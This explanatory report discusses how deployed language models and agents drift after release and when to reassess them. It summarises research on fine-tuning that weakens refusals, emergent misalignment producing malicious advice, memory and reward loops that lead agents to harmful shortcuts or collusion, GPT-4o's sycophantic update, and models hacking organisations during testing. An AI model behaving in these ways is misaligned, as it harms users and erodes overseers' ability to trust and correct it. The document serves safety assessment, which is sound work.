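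A randomised comparison is more convincing. A hospital could introduce the alert on randomly chosen wards and compare deaths there with deaths on the other wards. It has to plan this during the readiness assessment, because once every ward has the alert, no wards are left for comparison.

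## How language models and agents change after release

A language model can change in many more ways than a sepsis model, which can change in only a few because it turns a fixed list of measurements into a score. The hospital could train its letter model further on old letters, let the system keep notes on how each clinician likes drafts worded, or connect it to a drug database. An agent may even rewrite its own notes, tools or working methods.

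| Route | What changes | Who controls it | Would the model's developer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | The customer | Perhaps, if the training runs on the developer's computers, but not if the customer downloaded the model |
| Stored memory | Text that the system saves and later adds to the model's input | The deployer, and partly the users | Probably not, since saved notes look like any other input |
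| New tools and software | What the model can look up, check, retry or act on | The deployer | Only in part, through the requests the model makes |
| Self-revision | Any of the above | The agent, within the deployer's limits | Rarely, unless the developer also runs the agent |

Fine-tuning always changes the model, but the other ways of changing a system after release may not. If the model stays the same, the developer's test results may still be accurate for it, even when they are badly out of date for the system as a whole.

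### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Later training on an unrelated task can weaken that habit, even if the new examples contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with two models that were current at the time. They trained each model once through standard collections of everyday instructions and replies, then had GPT-4 judge its answers to dangerous requests. These are the shares judged harmful:

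| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5's final rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better.

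Both models are now old, but newer ones can have the same problem. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to dangerous requests before the training and 17.9% after it. They detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose about as much when they left out all the Korean examples. A team that retested only in English, or only in the languages it had trained on, could therefore have missed the increase.

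They also checked the classifier against people's judgments. For one trained version of the model, the classifier measured a rise of 14.1 percentage points. Three native Korean speakers, who didn't know which version had written each answer, found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. The classifier exaggerated real damage, perhaps because it reacted partly to the trained model's style. It also flagged more of that model's answers to harmless questions.

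Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no rise when they made random changes of the same size to the model's weights, which suggests that the damage doesn't come from just any change. Training the model to summarise news made it better at summarising but still raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points.

The evidence on medical fine-tuning is mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of high-risk medical questions. A medical version called UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, while another medical version of the same model did so for 4.8%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical training consistently improved safety, while three other medical models became less safe. The two papers tested different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. A hospital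 therefore can't learn much from a fine-tuned model's general reputation and has to test the model on the hospital's own tasks.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. For instance, it made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. With so few pairs, chance could plausibly explain this difference.

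A model that stops refusing dangerous requests after fine-tuning poses a new risk under the rule given earlier, but a developer can check for this before release by fine-tuning a copy and testing it. The training in these experiments was fairly realistic, since customers do fine-tune models on ordinary instructions and replies. A closed system like the hospital's is less likely to receive the kind of dangerous requests used in the tests.

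### Who sees the fine-tuned model

A developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers can inspect the customer's data, but if the data are harmless, it would have to test the finished model to find any problem. If the customer has downloaded the model, the developer may not even know that the new version exists.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse fine-tuned models from public hubs without repeating the original safety work. According to *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for measuring and repairing the damage fine-tuning does to a model's safety, the person who fine-tuned the model is best placed to do both. That seems right, but a hospital that downloads the model may not know what that person tested.

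OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict customers' ability to start fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until the company retires their base models, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its forum. These models could therefore remain in use for some time. Customers who still want to fine-tune may switch to downloadable models, which developers find hardest to monitor.

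### Emergent misalignment

Even harmless training can make a model more willing to help with a dangerous request. A model may also start volunteering malicious ideas in reply to innocent questions after it is trained on a narrow set of harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

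Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set and tested the resulting models with 44 questions designed to reveal broader misbehaviour.

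Training on every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, but training on correct answers to the same questions did not, so the cause was the wrong answers rather than the subject or the fine-tuning itself. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which someone checking the data is less likely to notice, had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

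Misalignment appeared in the tests once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The hospital's old letters are surely far more accurate than that, but Wang and colleagues warn that much smaller amounts of bad data can corrupt a model in other ways.

Later results vary widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But in *Activation Oracles* (2025), where the training data also included ordinary chat, only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Many real customers' training data would be similarly mixed.

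The most systematic comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible deterioration had occurred:

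**shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)**

If a model's rate of deception rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. These are the averages across behaviours and datasets:

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
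| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

As a control, they trained the same models on the same questions with good answers, and the shifts were near zero.

The two newest models shifted least, but the result for Qwen3.8-27B may be misleading. The fine-tuning method trains a small add-on to the model, and the add-on left a large part of this model untouched because of its unusual design. Ministral-3-14B also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its high score, rather than harmful tendencies. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

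They also found that a customer who runs only a common short test can miss the problem. Training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions that most researchers use, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

Wang and colleagues think that training a model on bad advice makes it imitate a villain. The model has already learned from its earlier training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. Since a villain would give bad advice, training on such advice makes the model more likely to say other things a villain might say. They found a pattern of internal activity, which they called the "toxic persona", that became stronger in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The pattern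 also grew stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any test questions had revealed a problem.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four downloadable models. They raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to as much as 62% by strengthening a single pattern. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

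Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's representation of each test question was to its representations of the training questions. The closer a test question was, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice). They also rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Changing the format should not have such a large effect if the model had simply adopted an evil character.

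There is some doubt about how easily developers can undo the effect. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery, but their good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the recovery disappeared. Their experiment used a different model and financial advice, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. Still, a customer who tries a quick repair should retest the model thoroughly.

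The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. The training could strengthen the villain, and questions similar to the training data could then bring it out. On either view, much of what determines the outcome is in the model before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training can predict how well it will behave on particular questions afterwards. The risk still counts as new, but these findings could eventually help assessors predict it.

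The conditions were mostly artificial, with thousands of wrong answers written by another model. When Wang and colleagues used natural text written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned before the training. If the hospital fine-tuned its model on old letters, weaker refusals would be a more likely problem than broad misalignment.

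### Stored memory

An agent with a memory saves notes about past tasks, and its software later adds some of them to the model's input. These notes can change the model's behavior even though its weights stay the same. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the word "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for when an agent changes itself in a harmful direction. They tested changes to an agent's memory, its tools, its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows) and the model itself.

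In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these notes:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| The harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25% of cases with notes, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Notes about ordinary software work thus produced a large change in the agent's behavior. But the comparison doesn't show whether the particular lessons caused the change, or whether any long passage about solving coding problems would have made the agent just as likely to write code.

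For another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a made-up history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. None of the seven models they tested behaved unsafely without the history, but leading models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases when it was included. In one example, an agent whose history showed success in reassuring patients told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths.

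The researchers designed these histories to be misleading, so the 60% doesn't measure how often a real agent would go wrong. In a more natural experiment, a customer service agent went through 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had given an unreasonable customer a refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A tester who stopped after 50 rounds would have seen no sign of the decline. The researchers checked only ten test questions at a time, so the exact timing of the change is uncertain.

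Telling agents to treat memories as references instead of rules helped somewhat. It cut the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4% and raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

The risk from bad notes in an agent's memory is latent if the agent has the memory from the start, because ordinary use is enough to bring it out, and new if the deployer adds the memory later. The damage should be easier to undo than damage from fine-tuning, because the deployer can delete the bad notes. To do so, the deployer needs dated copies of the memory and some way to tell which notes are bad.

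*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts an agent in the highest risk tier. Long-term memory scores 3, so every agent that has it is high-risk, even one that only remembers a shopping list. The paper also recommends a reassessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. This rule would not have prompted a reassessment of the customer service agent, which went wrong after only its notes changed.

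### Tools and surrounding software

Better tools can make an unchanged model more capable. A model that gets each step of a task right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task without an error about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the deployer adds a program that catches and corrects half of the errors, 95% of steps will be right and the completion rate will rise to about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The same improvement could help someone carry out a cyberattack, so tests that a developer ran before the better tools appeared can underestimate the risk.

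Software can also improve results by letting a model try several times. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for workflows that score well on coding problems. The search started with a single answer from the model and ended with a workflow that generated three answers independently and then chose among them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing in the workflow looks dangerous.

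Making three attempts at each request may explain most of this change. If a model refuses a request 36.3% of the time, the chance that it refuses three times in a row is 0.363³, or about 4.8%, which is close to the observed 5.6%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the software always selects an answer over a refusal. The second assumption is plausible because the researchers saw the software select more detailed answers even when they were more harmful. Over half of the harmful requests had already succeeded without the workflow, so it made an existing weakness appear more often rather than creating a new one.

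Some agents write their own tools and reuse them. In 25 tests, each agent first did a harmless task that might lead it to write a tool, then a similar task in which security mattered. Agents based on eight leading models acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the later tasks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in patients' ages and postcodes, which someone could use to identify them. This risk is new because the tool didn't exist when the agent was assessed.

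Agents can also download tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 test cases, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. When the researchers told it to check whether each project was safe, it still refused only 69% of the time. These figures don't measure how often an agent would install malicious code in practice, since most real projects contain none, but they do show that a hospital shouldn't let the agent decide which tools to install. The hospital could give the agent a fixed list of approved tools and have its software staff review any additions.

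### Agents that train themselves

Some research systems retrain their own models. Absolute Zero, for example, sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. In tests by Shao and colleagues, this training gradually made every version less safe. As with harmless fine-tuning, the data contained no explicitly harmful material. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and lost its caution about phishing websites.

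These results fit NIST's statement that risks may increase as systems adapt. However, several of the Absolute Zero models started without the usual safety training, so they are a poor guide to how much safety a finished commercial product would lose.

### Learning from rewards

An agent can learn bad habits without self-training. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether good habits from earlier training would survive if breaking them earned higher rewards. They did not change the model's weights during the tests, but showed it a record of its past actions and rewards.

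In the first experiment, agents solved maths problems with or without a programming tool. Using the tool cost 0.7 points and working without it cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The extra 0.5 points for the tool are therefore worth paying on an easy problem only if the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 1.2). On a hard problem, 10 points is enough (0.5 ÷ 5). The agents practised on easy problems for up to five rounds, and the researchers tested them on hard ones:

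| Model | Tool use: start | Tool use: after five rounds | Accuracy: start | Accuracy: after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with DPO to use the tool | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO to use the tool | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

DPO and GRPO are two common methods for training a model to prefer some behaviours over others. Both initially improved the model's behaviour, but the improvement disappeared after five rounds of easy problems. "Misalignment" is too strong a word for this, because the agents learned a rule that was sensible for easy problems and wrongly applied it to hard ones, as a person might.

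In another experiment, eight agents each decided whether to collude. The colluders' money grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. The others' money stayed the same. When four colluders were enough, the original model colluded 76.8% of the time. Training with GRPO had cut this to 35.7% at the start, but the rate rose again as the agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures often drove collusion almost to zero.

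Luck affects how a group behaves near the threshold. If each of the eight agents independently colludes with a probability of 35.7%, the chance that at least four do so in the first round is about 31%. Two identical groups could easily end up behaving in opposite ways because of what happens in that round, much as the police officers' first few visits determined where they went later. Testing one group once would therefore reveal little about how an identical group would behave.

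Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer only limited protection, but one of their experiments is more encouraging. Agents negotiated over a number, some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. Agents using the original Qwen model or GPT-4.1-mini increasingly abandoned their roles over six rounds, but agents trained with DPO mostly kept to theirs.

The maths and collusion experiments show that agents can learn unwanted behaviour when it is rewarded, but not how often real work rewards it, because the researchers chose rewards that favoured it. A deployer can partly control which behaviour is rewarded by choosing what the agent learns from. If the hospital's system saved drafts that clinicians signed unchanged as examples of success, it might gradually drop complicated medicine warnings, because clinicians often edit those. The hospital could prevent this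 by saving only drafts that a pharmacist had checked against the patient's record.

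## What should trigger a new assessment after release

A deployer that reassesses only after updates would have missed the decline of Shao and colleagues' customer service agent. Four kinds of trigger cover most cases, and each has a gap:

| Trigger | Example at the hospital | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A date | A full review every January | A fault that begins in February, for the next eleven months |
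| A change to the system | The developer supplies a new version of the model | Changes in the surroundings, and updates the hospital never hears about |
| An incident or new evidence | A pharmacist finds a wrong dose in a signed letter | Harm that nobody recognises or reports |
| Progress elsewhere | Criminals get a cheap tool for hiding instructions in scanned documents | Progress that the hospital doesn't follow |

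Fixed dates are the easiest trigger to enforce because it is always clear when a review is due. But they are slow to catch faults. With yearly reviews, a fault that starts at a random time lasts six months on average, even if the next review is certain to find it.

A change to the system is a better time to reassess it, provided that someone knows about the change. The Australian Government tells its agencies to watch for changes they didn't make themselves, such as a vendor's update, and suggests using contracts to make vendors report them. The hospital could also run the same hundred old letters through the system every night. A sudden jump in errors would reveal an update that the developer didn't report.

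Incidents are the most convincing evidence that a new assessment is needed, but by then someone may already have been hurt, so it is better for a developer to learn from incidents at other companies. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and found that its models had hacked three organisations. The earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Zvi takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice the next one. That doubt is fair, but the search also shows the value of treating a competitor's incident as a trigger for a new assessment.

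Organisations most easily forget to reassess a system when progress elsewhere makes it more capable, because the system itself has not changed. A model that could not carry out a cyberattack in January may be able to in June with better software around it. No single event marks this kind of change, so organisations often have to reassess on a schedule. Microsoft gives this reason for its six-monthly screening, which is meant to measure how much new fine-tuning methods and tools have added to a model's capabilities.

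### Five sets of rules

Most organisations combine several triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, requires regular Risk Reports on the catastrophic risks of all its models together. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The entry below comes from the code's chapter on the most advanced models.

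| Rules | Date | Change to the system | Incident or new evidence | Progress elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Government | At least every 12 months for high-risk uses | A material change in scope, usage or operation | Regular monitoring, with no specific trigger | Agencies should watch for changes in regulation |
| Microsoft | Screening at least every six months | Fine-tuning with more than a third of the base model's computation; a material change in a deployed model's risk | A review after a serious incident | Covered by the six-monthly screening |
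| NVIDIA (Simkin and colleagues) | Periodic, with no fixed interval | A significantly modified component | A hazard that is severe or frequent | The technology matures or operating conditions change |
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Left to the next Risk Report | Left to the next Risk Report |
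| EU code | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | New training, tools or uses that undermine the safety argument | Serious incidents and near misses | Developments that make earlier tests less valid |

The most sensible general rule is in the EU code, which requires a company to update its assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. This covers causes that nobody thought to list, but it works only if the company wrote down a clear argument. If the hospital's argument is that clinicians catch 95% of wrong doses, a new test showing 85% plainly undermines it, whereas almost no finding could undermine an argument that only says clinicians review the drafts.

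NVIDIA's list is similarly broad but has no numbers, so a team can always decide that its modification wasn't "significant". The consequences of a change are clearer. In an example from Simkin and colleagues, a product that moves from transport to defence needs a business unit leader's approval before release.

Microsoft's one-third rule is the most precise trigger, but probably the least informative about danger. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation went into another company's model, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) as the threshold. The European Commission uses the same fraction to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider.

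Suppose a developer trained a model on ten trillion words and a customer fine-tunes it on one million. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so the fine-tuning uses about one ten-millionth as much as the original training. That can be enough to weaken the model's refusals. A computation threshold can identify models that may have gained major new abilities, but it would miss a model whose refusals were weakened this way. Microsoft's other rule, which covers material changes in risk, could identify such a model if someone tests it.

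### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has a legal version of the change trigger. A provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, has to show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. This is called a conformity assessment, and the provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if it meets both of these conditions:

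- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
- The change affects whether the system meets the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

If the provider of the ranking software fixes a spelling mistake on a button, it doesn't need a new assessment, because the change is unplanned but harmless. If the provider adds video interviews and scores applicants' voices, the system may no longer meet the accuracy requirements, so it probably needs a new assessment. A customer can also trigger the rule, because an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

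The Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. Without this exemption, systems that keep learning would be impossible to sell, because every update would require a new assessment. The provider might document, for example, that the software will retrain every month on new applications, within stated limits on accuracy. A retrained version within those limits is not a substantial modification. The exemption is reasonable when the limits are narrow, but a provider has an incentive to describe its future changes as broadly as the assessor will allow.

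The definition also covers only changes to the system. If applicants learn which phrases the software ranks highly and fill their CVs with them, its rankings may become useless even if nobody modifies it. The Act deals with this through post-market monitoring. Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, and employers and other deployers must watch it in use and tell the provider about risks. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died.

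Most of this is not yet in force. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The duties to repeat an assessment and monitor a high-risk system will have little practical effect before those dates. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

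A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a final deadline. This exemption may discourage providers from improving old, mediocre systems, because a significant design change would bring the whole system under the law.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed method for medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

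The plan has three parts. For a sepsis alert, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain the model every three months on the hospital's own patients, using the same measurements |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Release a new version only if it catches at least 60% of sepsis cases, at least 20% of its alerts are correct, and it does no worse than the authorised version in any listed group of patients |
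| Assessment of their impact | Retraining should reduce errors caused by drift, but could make the alert worse for rare conditions |

If a new version fails the test, the hospital keeps the old one. If the manufacturer wants to use the alert to decide which patients can go home, it has to submit a new application, because the device must stay within its authorised use.

This is a good way to handle routine changes. The FDA in effect assesses a range of future devices and sets the conditions before anyone has a new version to defend. Without such a plan, a manufacturer might not update a drifting model because it would take too much paperwork.

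But a plan can fail even if the manufacturer follows it. Suppose a version that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the engineers try 20 such versions and keep the first that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test cases for each.

The test can also go out of date. If the alert helps doctors prevent sepsis, it distorts the records, as described earlier, and a model retrained on those records could pass every check and still be worse. The plan also applies only to the manufacturer, so it doesn't prevent a hospital from halving the number of nurses who respond to alerts.

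Plans work best when engineers can describe the possible changes precisely. A few numbers can set useful limits for a sepsis alert, but the hospital's language model writes free text, and its developer may change thousands of behaviours in a single update. The hospital could still set limits on the errors it cares about most, such as wrong doses and letters to the wrong patient, but a new version could stay within those limits and introduce other problems, such as playing down patients' symptoms.

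### Small changes that add up

A trigger based on the size of each change can fail without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose an organisation requires a new assessment if an update raises a risk measure by 10% or more. It makes ten updates, and each adds 3%. None reaches the trigger, but the total is:

**1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34, a rise of about 34%**

If the hospital's letters started with 50 wrong doses a year, they would now have about 67.

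The solution is to compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. The total rise is 9.3% after three updates and 12.6% after four, so the fourth update triggers an assessment.

This is much better, but the baseline can still rise gradually. If the board accepts the extra 12.6% and makes the fourth version the new baseline, the next assessment comes at the eighth update, when the risk is almost 27% higher than at the start. The board might accept that as well, since the risk is again only 12.6% higher than in the last version it approved. The hospital therefore also needs a fixed ceiling, such as 60 wrong doses a year, that stays the same when the board approves a new version.

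Such small changes are hard to measure. With about one wrong dose in 1,000 letters, a test of 3,000 letters would find about three errors at the start and four after all ten updates, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 34% rise at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the hospital would need to test more than 150,000 letters on each version.

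A more common warning sign is easier to track. If clinicians correct 20% of drafts at first and the rate also rises by 34%, to about 27%, roughly 600 drafts from each version would be enough to detect the increase. Corrections are only an indirect measure, and the rate could fall because clinicians have become careless. The hospital should also plant errors in some drafts to check whether clinicians are still reading them.

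Changes can also combine to create risks that a percentage doesn't measure. For example, one update might let the system read scanned notes, another might let it remember earlier letters, and a third might let it send appointment notices. Each might look safe alone, but together they could let a hidden instruction in a scanned note influence letters to other patients weeks later. An assessor who looks only at the latest change will miss this, so every full assessment should start by examining what the whole system can now do.

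### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a team that checks every update can release a bad one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

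According to the account OpenAI published on 2 May, the update had gone through the usual checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally but had no launch test for it. It decided to release the update because of the good test results and the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

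The user trial was a particularly poor check for sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident. The same preference had helped to cause the problem, because the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI also suspected that several changes in the same update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together made the model sycophantic. The changes included better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

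By Sunday 27 April, the complaints were clear enough for OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem within hours. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could roll back quickly because it still had a working older version. A deployer that lets its supplier delete the old version after each update could not have rolled back.

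OpenAI then changed its review. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, can now block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also promised to:

- give more weight to testers' own impressions
- add tests for sycophancy
- let some users volunteer to try updates early
- announce even small updates, because it hadn't expected this one to matter much

Giving testers' impressions more weight is probably the most valuable change, because they can catch faults for which no test exists yet. But someone will find almost any update slightly off, and a company that stopped every time would release almost nothing. A workable compromise is to have a vague concern trigger a short investigation. In April 2025, a few hours spent asking the new version for advice about bad decisions might have been enough to reveal the problem.

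### Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's review

To account for small changes that add up, Anthropic's policy requires it to assess its models together at regular intervals. Each Risk Report must cover all the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must also explain where safeguards have changed or failed since the last report, and whether the decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. The chief executive and a designated safety official approve each report.

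The reports go out of date quickly. Each describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August came out on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July, the full 30 days earlier. If the next report comes out six months later, the public's latest full assessment will be about seven months old by then. The extra triggers for more capable models fill part of this gap.

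One of the risks in the August report is that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. Anthropic's threshold is met if progress reaches twice its normal rate, plausibly because of AI, and this is likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if developers normally use three times as much computation each year and use it three times as efficiently, progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. At twice that rate, developers would make two years' progress in one, or about 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

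In August 2026, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Its best tests were no longer much help because the models had reached the top of the scale (the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

METR then studied the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but said these models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

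The disagreement was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

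METR is right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. In a separate study published the same day, METR estimated in its main analysis of benchmark scores that progress after October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With this much uncertainty, an organisation can stay below a threshold for months by rounding in its own favour. It would be safer to act once the organisation can no longer show that it is below the threshold, or to set an earlier threshold that is easier to measure. Anthropic suggests in its policy that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible.

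If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public report, the policy requires a full review by at least one outside organisation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

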